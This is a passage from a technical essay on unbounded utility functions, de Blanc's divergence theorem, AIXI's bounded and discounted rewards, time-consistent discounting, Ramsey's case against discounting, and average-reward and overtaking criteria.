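The utility test in the third step may never finish for some strings. To keep the search from getting stuck, the environment tests all strings in parallel, each for longer and longer. So if program $k$ finishes, $G(k)$ is a proper computable environment.

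Let $q(n)$ be the largest value of $1/\rho(G(k))$ among the first $n$ programs. This function is computable, so $B(n)$ is at least $q(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. For each such $n$, one of the first $n$ programs outputs $B(n)$, and the world built from it has

$$\text{probability} \times \text{utility} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{q(n)} \times B(n) \;\geq\; 1.$$

Since $B(n)$ grows without limit, infinitely many worlds each contribute at least 1 to the positive part of the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The expected utility is then either plus infinity or undefined.

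Experience doesn't help the agent, because each of these worlds would have produced exactly what the agent has seen so far, so by Bayes's rule the evidence can't have lowered their probabilities. A world that has behaved normally for 14 billion years but will start to yield enormous utilities tomorrow fits the data as well as one that will continue as before.

De Blanc also shows, as corollaries, that if utility is computably unbounded from below, every policy has an expected utility that is either minus infinity or undefined, and that if it is computably unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined. This is worse than the Pasadena game, which an agent could decline to play. Garrabrant's proposal to admit only lotteries whose sums converge absolutely doesn't help, because it would leave this agent with no admissible options.

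### What the agent would do

An agent with unbounded utility and a universal prior can't use expected utility to choose between paying a mugger and refusing, because both have infinite or undefined expected utilities. The calculation in Pascal's case favored paying because it included only one large payoff, but this agent must also consider worlds in which refusing leads to an even larger one. The same problem arises for any other two policies.

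If every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity, all policies are tied. AIXI's rule for choosing actions allows it to break ties arbitrarily, so the agent could hand over its wallet, keep it or do anything else. If the expected utilities are undefined, the rule selects no action. In *Comments on Pascal's Mugging*, a forum writer wonders whether such an agent "just crashes".

The worlds in de Blanc's proof don't depend on the agent's actions, so they add the same amount to every policy. Colyvan's relative expectation, which compares options state by state, would cancel them. But the proof is easy to change so that they don't cancel. Suppose two policies choose different actions now. Some computable worlds show the high-utility string only if the agent takes the first action, and others only if it takes the second. By the same argument, each kind makes infinitely many contributions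 of at least 1. The positive differences between the policies therefore sum to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so relative expectation doesn't rank the policies either.

A real machine could consider only finitely many hypotheses, so all its expected utilities would be finite and de Blanc's theorem would not apply. We can only infer how such a machine would behave, but a simple model suggests that its choices would be unstable. Suppose hypothesis $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$, and that under it one action yields $4^n$ units of utility and the other yields nothing. The better action is paying the mugger when $n$ is odd and refusing when $n$ is even.

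| Hypotheses considered | Latest one favours | Its probability | Its stake | Expected advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paying | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | refusing | 1/4 | 16 | −2 |
| 3 | paying | 1/8 | 64 | 6 |
| 4 | refusing | 1/16 | 256 | −10 |
| 5 | paying | 1/32 | 1,024 | 22 |

Each new hypothesis outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the decision depends entirely on where the agent stops. With more computing time, the agent keeps reversing its choice, each time with a larger expected advantage. In this model the agent sometimes pays the mugger, but only because it stopped before reaching a hypothesis with a larger stake on the other side.

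The choice would be stable if all the hypotheses with the largest stakes favoured the same action. The universal prior gives little reason to expect this, because swapping the two actions in a program that rewards paying produces one that rewards refusing and is only a few bits longer.

### Four ways out

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could assign utility to more than its perceptions, use an uncomputable utility function, consider fewer hypotheses or use a bounded utility function.

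De Blanc thinks the assumption about perceptions is perhaps his most questionable. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about the families themselves. Without it, his theorem doesn't apply, but the expected utilities may still diverge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished draft, describes an agent that values every happy life equally, whether or not it observes the life. One program hard-codes everything the agent has seen and then simulates $m\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m$ long and happy lives. It needs a huge fixed number of bits, plus about $\log_2 m$ bits to specify $m$. Its probability is therefore roughly proportional to $1/m$, while its utility grows far faster than $m$.

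By the draft's own account, the argument relies on the odd assumption that the computer running the universe has a workspace whose contents aren't real. Without such a workspace, the computation of $m\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m$ would be part of the world. This probably makes little difference to the result, since working out a large number shouldn't affect the value of a world much. An agent that cares about the world beyond its perceptions can still avoid divergence if its utility function happens to give little value to worlds of this kind, but expected utility still diverges for an agent that simply counts lives.

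The second way to avoid the problem is to use an uncomputable utility function. In de Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. This utility function is unbounded, but he states that the expected utility of any policy is finite. That is correct for the prior he uses as an illustration, which gives program number $i$ a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. If the agent follows a computable policy, the perceptions that program $i$ produces have complexity at most about $\log_2 i$, plus smaller terms, and the sum of $2^{-i}\log_2 i$ is finite.

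The example fails under the usual weights of $2^{-K}$. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves that the sum of $K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}$ over all finite strings $s$ is infinite. If the sum were finite, dividing each term by it would give a probability distribution that exceeds the universal one by a factor proportional to $K(s)$, which has no upper limit. But no distribution of this kind can exceed the universal one by more than a constant factor, so the sum must be infinite. The result carries over to de Blanc's agent because for each string there is a simple world that shows the agent that string and then nothing new.

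Some unbounded, uncomputable utility functions have finite expected utility under the universal prior. Suppose that actions make no difference and that we list the hypotheses from most to least probable. Suppose also that an outcome has a utility of at least $k$ only if every hypothesis that produces it lies in a tail of the list with total probability below $2^{-k}$. The expected utility is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. By de Blanc's theorem, no program could keep finding outcomes and verifying that their utilities were higher and higher, so an agent with such a utility function would care about improvements without limit but could not reliably recognise them.

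The third way out is to consider fewer hypotheses, for example by limiting how long programs may run. A time limit isn't enough by itself, because *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the sum of complexity times probability still diverges. An agent could instead keep every program but assume that each step of computation has a small chance, say one in a million, of ending the world. If each step can add at most one unit of utility, expected utility can't exceed a million. But if the agent's utility is a number that it reads on a screen, each step can add another digit. The possible utility then grows tenfold per step while its probability hardly falls, so the sum diverges again.

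Hanson's leverage penalty also keeps every hypothesis, but it lowers the probability of worlds in which the agent can affect a lot. If a prior with this penalty makes all expected utilities finite, it must violate de Blanc's second assumption, so no computable function gives a positive lower bound on its probabilities.

The fourth and simplest solution is to use a bounded utility function. If every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, every expected utility also lies between 0 and 1, whichever prior the agent uses.

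### How AIXI avoids the problem

AIXI takes the fourth way out. Leike and Hutter assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the agent multiplies the reward at time $t$ by a weight $\gamma_t$. These weights have a finite sum, so the weighted total of the rewards can't exceed that sum. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use weights that shrink by a constant factor $\gamma$ at each step and scale the total so that it lies between 0 and 1:

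$$R = (1-\gamma)\left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right).$$

The mugger can then offer at most 1 unit of utility. If AIXI gives the offer a $10^{-16}$ chance of being genuine, the offer's expected utility is at most $10^{-16}$, however many happy days the mugger promises.

Neither bounding the rewards nor discounting them is enough alone to guarantee that expected utility converges. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to an infinite total. With discounting but no limit on rewards, a world could give a reward of $n^2$ in a single step, and the contributions to expected utility would grow as before.

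*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes an alternative to discounting, in which the agent considers only environments whose total reward is bounded. This seems natural for a game like chess, whose designers can build the limit into the rules.

Bounding the total also makes approximations reliable. Leaving out hypotheses with a combined probability of 0.001 can change a policy's expected utility by at most 0.001. The reversals in the table can't continue, because later hypotheses have less and less effect.

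AIXI's ranking of policies still depends on the universal computer that defines its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. Switching computers changes each hypothesis's weight only by a limited factor. This can change which policy ranks best but can't make the divergent sums converge, so de Blanc's theorem applies to an agent with unbounded utility whichever universal computer it uses.

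### Continuous utility functions

AIXI maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but an agent could have many other goals. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum with any continuous function $u$ that assigns a non-negative utility to each history of actions and percepts, where a percept is what the agent receives at each step. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of $u$ under the universal mixture. Some histories in this model are finite, because some programs stop producing percepts.

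A utility function is continuous if, as we see more of a history, the range of utilities that its continuations could have narrows to a single number. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every continuous utility function has an optimal policy. They also show that an optimal policy may not exist without continuity, using an example in which the reward is always larger if the agent waits another step.

Their construction doesn't explicitly require utility to be bounded, but continuity implies a bound because the agent has only finitely many possible actions and percepts. Suppose $u$ were unbounded. Since there are finitely many possible first steps, there must be at least one after which utilities are still unbounded. By the same reasoning, it can be followed by a second step after which utilities are still unbounded. Continuing this way gives an infinite history $\omega$ such that, for every $n$,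 the histories sharing its first $n$ steps have unbounded utilities. But continuity requires the utilities of these histories to approach the finite number $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. This is a contradiction, so $u$ must be bounded.

Suppose, for example, that each day is either good or bad, and that an agent's utility is the number of good days before the first bad one. After 1,000 good days, the final utility could still be any whole number from 1,000 up, and even after a million it has no upper limit. This utility function is therefore not continuous at the history in which every day is good, whatever finite utility we give it there. If we replace the number of good days $n$ with $1 - 0.99^n$ and give the endless run of good days a utility of 1, the function becomes continuous. After 1,000 good days, the final utility must then lie between about 0.99996 and 1.

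The number of possible percepts matters too. If a percept could be any whole number, an agent's utility could equal the first number it saw. That function is continuous, because the first percept determines its value, but it has no upper limit. De Blanc's theorem covers this agent because he allows infinitely many possible percepts.

He also allows the set of perceptions to be finite, in which case any utility function that is computable by his definition is continuous and therefore bounded. The theorem still covers the agent that counts good days, because it requires only that a program can find arbitrarily high guaranteed minimum levels of utility. Once the first bad day has come, a program can count the good days before it.

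## Discounting rewards over an infinite future

AIXI's total reward is finite partly because later rewards count for less. Discounting also distinguishes the stream 1, 1, 1, … from the stream 2, 2, 2, …, although both have infinite totals without it. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson introduced a model that gives later rewards less weight. In its standard form, the weight falls by a constant factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

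$$V = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

This is geometric discounting. At γ = 0.9, the two streams are worth 10 and 20.

### Why the discounted sum is finite

Let $S_n = 1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}$ be the combined weight of the first $n$ rewards. Multiplying by γ moves every term one place along, so $S_n - \gamma S_n = 1 - \gamma^n$, and

$$S_n = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

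If no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the absolute values of the discounted rewards add up to at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. The sum therefore converges absolutely, and the same bound applies to every policy's expected value.

The argument fails without the limit on rewards. If the rewards are 1, 2, 4, 8, …, the discounted rewards at γ = 0.9 are 1, 1.8, 3.24, 5.83, …, and their sum is infinite. A factor below 1/2 would make this sum converge, but for any γ there is a stream of rewards whose discounted sum diverges. If the reward at each step $t$ is $1/\gamma^{t-1}$, every step adds 1 to the discounted sum, as each prize does to the expected utility in Menger's construction.

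Unbounded rewards can still have a finite discounted sum if they grow slowly enough. The stream 1, 2, 3, … has a discounted sum of 100 at γ = 0.9. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give the condition $\gamma\alpha^s < 1$ for discounted utility to be finite when consumption grows by a factor α each period and utility is consumption to the power $s$. If consumption grows by 3 percent a year and utility is its square root, γ must be below about 0.985.

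### How discounting changes choices

Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 1 at every step forever, or nothing for ten steps and then 2 at every step forever. Without discounting, both totals are infinite, although the second option's running total is ahead from step 21 on. With a discount factor γ, the first option is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the second $2\gamma^{10}/(1-\gamma)$. The agent waits only if $2\gamma^{10} > 1$, so γ must be above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9 the options are worth 10 and 7.0, and at γ = 0.95 they are worth 20 and 23.9.

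An agent needs a higher γ to accept a longer delay. With γ = 0.95, it would refuse to wait 14 steps for the same improvement. It would also refuse to wait 200 steps for a reward of 1,000 per step forever, because that is worth only 0.035 times as much as a reward of 1 per step forever starting now.

At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so a reward of 23,000 at that distance is worth slightly less than a reward of 1 now. In general, rewards after the first $h$ steps carry a fraction $\gamma^h$ of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. For geometric discounting, this is $\ln \varepsilon / \ln \gamma$, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, half the weight lies in the first 69 steps and 99 percent in the first 459.

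A short effective horizon makes planning easier because an agent can ignore what happens beyond it with little loss. But Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Raising γ towards 1 lengthens the horizon, but taking the limit creates new problems.

A fixed horizon can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, and another pays either 1 every time or nothing every time. Trying the second machine once reveals which kind it is and loses the agent at most 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the agent tries it only if it thinks the probability that the machine always pays 1 is at least about 0.0099. An agent that puts this probability at 0.005 never tries the machine, and if the machine does always pay 1, the agent earns half of what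 it could have earned, forever.

### Other discount schedules

Some non-geometric weights also have a finite sum. The table shows examples, in which each weight applies to a fixed date $k$.

| Weight of reward $k$ | Sum of weights | Steps that contain half the remaining weight, at step $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | $m$ | half the steps left |
| $\gamma^k$ | finite | the same at every step |
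| $1/(k(k+1))$ | 1 | $k$ |
| $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, from $k = 2$ | finite | about $k^2$ |
| $1/k$ | infinite | none |
| 1 | infinite | none |

With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. At step 10, half the remaining weight lies within the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, within the next 1,000. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. He adds that people aged $k$ probably don't plan much more than $k$ years ahead. An agent with these weights eventually tries the second slot machine. If it gives the machine a 0.005 chance of being the good kind, its best plan is to try the machine after about 400 steps.

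Other schedules make an agent reverse its plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $d$ days away a weight of $1/(1 + \kappa d)$, produces this pattern. If $\kappa = 0.2$, the \$100 is worth 14.3 and the \$110 is worth 15.3 at first, so the agent plans to wait for the \$110. Thirty days later they are worth 100 and 91.7, so the agent takes the \$100. Hyperbolic weights also have an infinite sum. Raising them to a power above 1 makes the sum finite but doesn't prevent reversals.

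Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when reversals can't happen. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k.$$

For an agent's preferences between future rewards to stay the same as time passes, the relative weights of any two future dates must stay the same too. The agent's later values are then its original values multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't change any ranking. If the relative weights of two dates do change, we can choose a reward at each date so that the agent's preference between them switches.

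All the finite-sum schedules in the table meet this condition if the agent keeps the same weight for each date. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, as in the hyperbolic case, only geometric discounting meets it. Suppose a reward $k$ steps away has weight $w_k$. Today, the rewards one and two steps away have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Tomorrow, the same rewards will have weights $w_0$ and $w_1$. Their ratio stays the same only if $w_2/w_1 = w_1/w_0$. Repeating this for later rewards shows that every weight is the same multiple of the one before.

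### An agent that postpones forever

Reversals can do much more harm than making an agent take \$100 instead of \$110. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect one reward, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. Suppose the agent cares equally about the current step and the next, and not at all about later ones. At step 1, it plans to collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it prefers to wait for 3/4. It keeps postponing and never collects anything. An agent with geometric discounting at γ = 0.9 plans from the start to collect 3/4 at step 3, and does so.

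*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives a similar example, in which a smoker can accept a loss to quit or die painfully later, but procrastinates and never quits. A more sophisticated agent predicts how its preferences will change and chooses a plan that none of its future selves will want to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a plan always exists if rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, but there may be several. In their example, the agent could plan to collect at the first odd step or the first even step. It waits at step 1 if it expects to collect at step 2, and collects at step 1 if it expects to wait at step 2. The first self does best with the even plan, which gives it 2/3.

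Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also use a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems because few strategic games reward endless postponement. They also prove that small departures from a consistent schedule, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

### Discounting in current reinforcement learning

Recent theoretical work still relies on weights with a finite sum. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter required only that the weights be non-negative and have a finite sum. The following year, Kim and Lee extended their results for geometric weights to other schedules that fall at least as fast as some geometric one. Such schedules keep the effective horizon below a fixed limit at every step, so the extension doesn't cover weights of $1/(k(k+1))$.

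Wyeth and Hutter note that frontier AI systems are now trained mainly by next-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. This involves no future rewards to discount. They add that reinforcement learning still plays an important role. When developers reward a language model for a complete response of limited length, the total reward is finite without discounting. Discounting each token would also weaken the training signal. If the only reward comes at the end of a response of about 1,000 tokens, γ = 0.99 gives it a weight of about 0.00004 at the first token.

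### Koopmans's axioms

Avoiding infinite totals is a practical reason to discount, but it doesn't show that later rewards matter less. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple conditions on preferences over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of options. Bleichrodt and colleagues give a cleaner version. Besides completeness and transitivity, their conditions are:

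- Sensitivity: what happens in the first period can make a difference.
- Independence: trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later.
- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same item, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change their ranking.
- Continuity: for streams that are constant from some period on, tiny changes to the early items and the constant part don't make preferences jump.
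- Constant equivalence: every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream.
- Tail robustness: if a stream is better than a constant one, it stays better when we replace everything after some late enough period with that constant. The same holds for "worse".

An agent meets these conditions if and only if it maximises a geometrically discounted sum of some continuous utility function that isn't constant. The proof first shows that the value of a stream is a sum in which each period's utility has γ times the weight of the previous period's. It then considers the value $W(x)$ of receiving $x$ forever. Receiving $x$ now and then $x$ forever is the same stream, so

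$$W(x) = u(x) + \gamma W(x).$$

If γ = 1, then $u(x)$ must be 0 for every $x$, and the agent cares about nothing, which violates sensitivity. If γ is above 1, $W(x) = u(x)/(1-\gamma)$ falls as $u(x)$ rises. Such an agent might prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefer eating bread forever to eating cake forever. Tail robustness rules this out, so γ must be below 1.

None of the conditions explicitly requires earlier rewards to matter more. But an agent that counts all periods equally violates continuity. It prefers the stream 2, 1, 1, 1, … to 1, 1, 1, 1, …, because it gains 1 and loses nothing. It also prefers 1, 1, 1, 1, … to 2, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, …, because a loss of 0.001 per period eventually exceeds the gain of 1. Any constant loss per period, however small, reverses the ranking. Continuity forbids this, so an argument for discounting that assumes continuity already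 excludes agents that count all periods equally.

Koopmans's original conditions also imply bounded utility, which he did not intend. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that if utility were unbounded, some streams would have infinite discounted utility. These streams would rank above all the others, but there would be no lowest one among them, because we could always make one item slightly worse. There would also be no highest stream with finite discounted utility. But Koopmans assumed that the values of all streams fill an interval of numbers, and an interval can't be split into a lower part with no highest number and an upper part with no lowest. Bleichrodt and colleagues allow unbounded utility by having the agent rank only streams with finite discounted utility, much as Garrabrant restricted the lotteries an agent must rank.

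### Ramsey's objection

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey studied how much a nation should save and refused to discount the future. He called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. If a society discounts lives by a factor of γ = 0.99 per year, one life today counts for as much as about 23,000 lives 1,000 years from now.

Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up how far enjoyment falls short of Bliss, his name for the highest level the economy could reach or approach. If the shortfall is 4 in the first year and halves every year, the total is 8, and a society can try to make this total as small as possible. The method works only if the shortfall shrinks fast enough for the total to be finite.

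When Ramsey considered discounting later in the paper, he insisted on a constant rate. Suppose people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years at a higher rate than later ones. They would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. The two generations would disagree about how to weigh those years, just as a hyperbolic discounter disagrees with their later self.

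The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) reports that philosophers have mostly sided with Ramsey against discounting, while economists mostly have not. One reason to discount is that investment yields a return, so treating all generations equally can require great sacrifices from the present one. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. But discounting can leave later generations badly off. In one model where production needs an exhaustible resource, consumption falls towards zero under the best plan with discounting but grows indefinitely under the best plan without it.

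In some cases, there is no best plan without discounting. In an example credited to David Gale, infinitely many generations must share a cake. If each extra bite adds less well-being than the last, making unequal shares more equal is always an improvement. But the only equal division gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per generation, and utility equal to the square root of consumption, there is a best plan, in which each generation eats 19 percent of what is left. The 11th generation gets about 2.3 percent of the original cake, and the 51st gets about 1/200,000 of it.

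A paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* finds a similar difficulty when the population grows forever. Its method works without discounting if welfare is measured per person, but not if welfare is weighted by the number of people. The paper suggests that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". Equal weights may therefore fail to identify a best plan, but this doesn't answer Ramsey's charge that unequal weights are unfair.

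The charge is also weaker against an agent that discounts only its own rewards. Ramsey himself seems to have discounted the future in an earlier after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was using a personal discount rate in the talk but discussing a public one in the paper.

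### Discounting as a chance that the process ends

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Ramsey followed, also thought that the date of a person's happiness doesn't affect its value. But he accepted that effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain. This gives a reason to discount that doesn't rely on impatience. As Lattimore and Hutter note, γ can represent an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. Its chance of living to receive reward $t$ is $\gamma^{t-1}$, so its expected total reward without discounting is

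$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots,$$

which is the discounted sum. The machine in the first section that breaks down with probability 1/2 after each payment is the case γ = 1/2.

On this view, a later reward counts in full if it arrives, so γ is determined by the actual risk that it won't. If a society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, γ should be 0.999. Using 0.99 would add a discount for impatience on top of the risk.

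A single discount factor also can't represent a risk that depends on what the agent does. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, one action is safe and gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the process before each reward. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3, although it would be worth 2 if the process could not end.

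Uncertainty about the risk can also make the total infinite again. Ord points out that this can happen even if the agent is certain that there is some constant chance of ending at each step. Suppose this chance is 1/2 with probability 1/2, 1/4 with probability 1/4, 1/8 with probability 1/8 and so on. A process with a $2^{-n}$ chance of ending at each step lasts $2^n$ steps on average, so the overall expected duration is

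$$\frac12 \times 2 + \frac14 \times 4 + \frac18 \times 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$$

This is the St Petersburg game again, with steps in place of money.

Ord's example is a process whose chance of ending at each step, $h$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some limit $K$. The expected duration is the average of $1/h$ over that range, which is infinite. If $K$ is 0.1, the process has about a 1 in 100 chance of lasting more than 1,000 steps. If $h$ were known to be 0.05, the average of that range, the probability would be about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

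The infinity comes from extremely small values of $h$. If the agent could rule out values below one in a trillion, the expected duration would be only about 253 steps. But it would need a reason to rule them out, and any positive probability that the process never ends would make the expected duration infinite. The expected duration can also be infinite if the risk of ending declines over time. If the chance of ending is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, the process is certain to end, but its expected duration is infinite.

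In Ord's example with $K = 0.1$, the chance of reaching a distant step $t$ is about $10/t$. Used as discount weights, these chances resemble hyperbolic ones, but they don't make the agent reverse its plans. If the agent survives to step $k$, it uses Bayes's rule to divide the chance of reaching every later step by the chance of reaching step $k$, so the relative weights stay the same, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. The agent also becomes more farsighted, because surviving is evidence that the risk is low.

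But the weights sum to infinity, so a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step again both have infinite expected totals. To rank the two streams by their totals, the agent would have to add some impatience, which Ramsey objected to.

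## Average reward, overtaking and Blackwell optimality without discounting

Several criteria rank a reward of 2 at every step above a reward of 1 at every step while weighting all steps equally or almost equally. The simplest compares average reward per step instead of total reward.

### Average reward

The average reward of a stream is the limit of its running averages:

$$g = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{n}.$$

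We compute a policy's average reward from its expected reward at each step. An agent that maximises average reward is extremely patient. It would give up a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, or ten million, to receive 2 per step afterwards. It would also try the second slot machine from the previous section, however unlikely it is to be the good kind, because losing one payment doesn't change the average.

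The limit may not exist, even if rewards stay between 0 and 1. Hutter's example is a stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. Its running average is exactly 1/3 after every run of 0s and close to 2/3 after every long run of 1s, so it never converges. The usual remedy is to take the lower limit, which is the largest number $g$ such that the running average eventually stays above any number smaller than $g$. Here it is 1/3. An agent that uses the lower limit would prefer a reward of 0.4 at every step to Hutter's stream, while an agent that uses the upper limit, 2/3, would prefer the stream.

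This problem doesn't arise in a finite decision process, where there are finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, its average reward exists.

However, average reward ignores any finite loss. The streams 10, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … both have an average of 1, although the first is better by 10 units. Adding a trillion steps of the worst possible reward would not change the average either. Average reward can even ignore an infinite loss. Suppose a stream pays 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing at other steps. Its total is infinite, but after $n$ steps it has paid only about $\sqrt{n}$, so its average is zero, the same as receiving nothing forever.

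A tiny change in a policy can also drastically change its average reward. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step until it leaves a certain state, and nothing after that. If it never leaves, its average is 1. If it leaves with a probability of one in a trillion at each step, it is certain to leave eventually, so its average is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy's value is 100 if the agent never leaves, and the same change lowers it by only about one part in ten billion. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that such jumps can make it inefficient to improve a policy by small adjustments.

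### Bias and overtaking

To recover the finite differences that the average misses, we can subtract the average from each reward and add up what is left. The result is called the bias:

$$h = \lim_{n \to \infty} \bigl[(r_1 - g) + (r_2 - g) + \cdots + (r_n - g)\bigr].$$

The bias of a reward stream is the sum of the differences between each reward and the stream's long-run average. If the running totals of these differences keep cycling, the bias is the long-run average of those totals. The streams 10, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … both have an average of 1, but their biases are 9 and −1, which differ by the extra 10 in the first stream. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average reward.

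The overtaking criterion compares running totals directly. It ranks stream $x$ above stream $y$ if there is a step $T$ such that

$$x_1 + \cdots + x_n > y_1 + \cdots + y_n \quad \text{for all } n > T.$$

At every step, the running total of 10, 1, 1, 1, … is 10 units higher than that of 0, 1, 1, 1, …, so the first stream overtakes the second. Ord notes that hyperreal sums rank streams exactly as overtaking does if we count one stream as better only when its hyperreal sum is higher under every ultrafilter.

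But it is possible that neither stream stays ahead:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second stream | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First running total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Second running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Lead of the first | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The lead alternates forever, so overtaking doesn't rank the two streams. Both have an average reward of 1, and their biases are equal too. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the running totals are 0, −1, 0, −1, … for the first stream and −1, 0, −1, 0, … for the second, and both sequences average −1/2.

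This can happen in a decision process with only three states. Suppose two of the states form a loop with alternating rewards of 0 and 2. From the third state, the agent can either receive 1 and enter the loop where the next reward is 0, or receive nothing and enter where the next reward is 2. These options produce the two streams in the table, so no policy is best by the overtaking criterion.

Discounting does rank them. With a discount factor γ, the first stream is worth $1 + 2\gamma^2 + 2\gamma^4 + \cdots = (1+\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma^2)$ and the second is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The difference is

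$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma + \gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma)} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

This is positive for every γ below 1, so the first stream always has the higher value. Its advantage is about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and it shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

### From discounted value to average value

As γ approaches 1, discounted values generally become infinite, but multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ keeps them on the scale of a single reward. Let $A_n$ be the average of the first $n$ rewards. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

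$$(1-\gamma)\left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right) = (1-\gamma)^2\left(A_1 + 2\gamma A_2 + 3\gamma^2 A_3 + \cdots\right).$$

The weights on the right add up to 1, so the scaled discounted value is a weighted average of the running averages. As γ approaches 1, almost all the weight moves to ever later running averages, so if these converge to $g$, the scaled discounted value does too. For the stream 10, 1, 1, 1, …, the scaled discounted value is $1 + 9(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.9 at γ = 0.9 and 1.09 at γ = 0.99.

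Hutter's 2006 theorem concerns a different limit, in which the weights stay fixed and the agent gets older. The discounted value at step $k$ is the weighted sum of all rewards from $k$ on, divided by their total weight. Hutter proved that if this value converges as $k$ grows and the average reward also exists, the two limits are equal. The theorem applies to any bounded rewards and any positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

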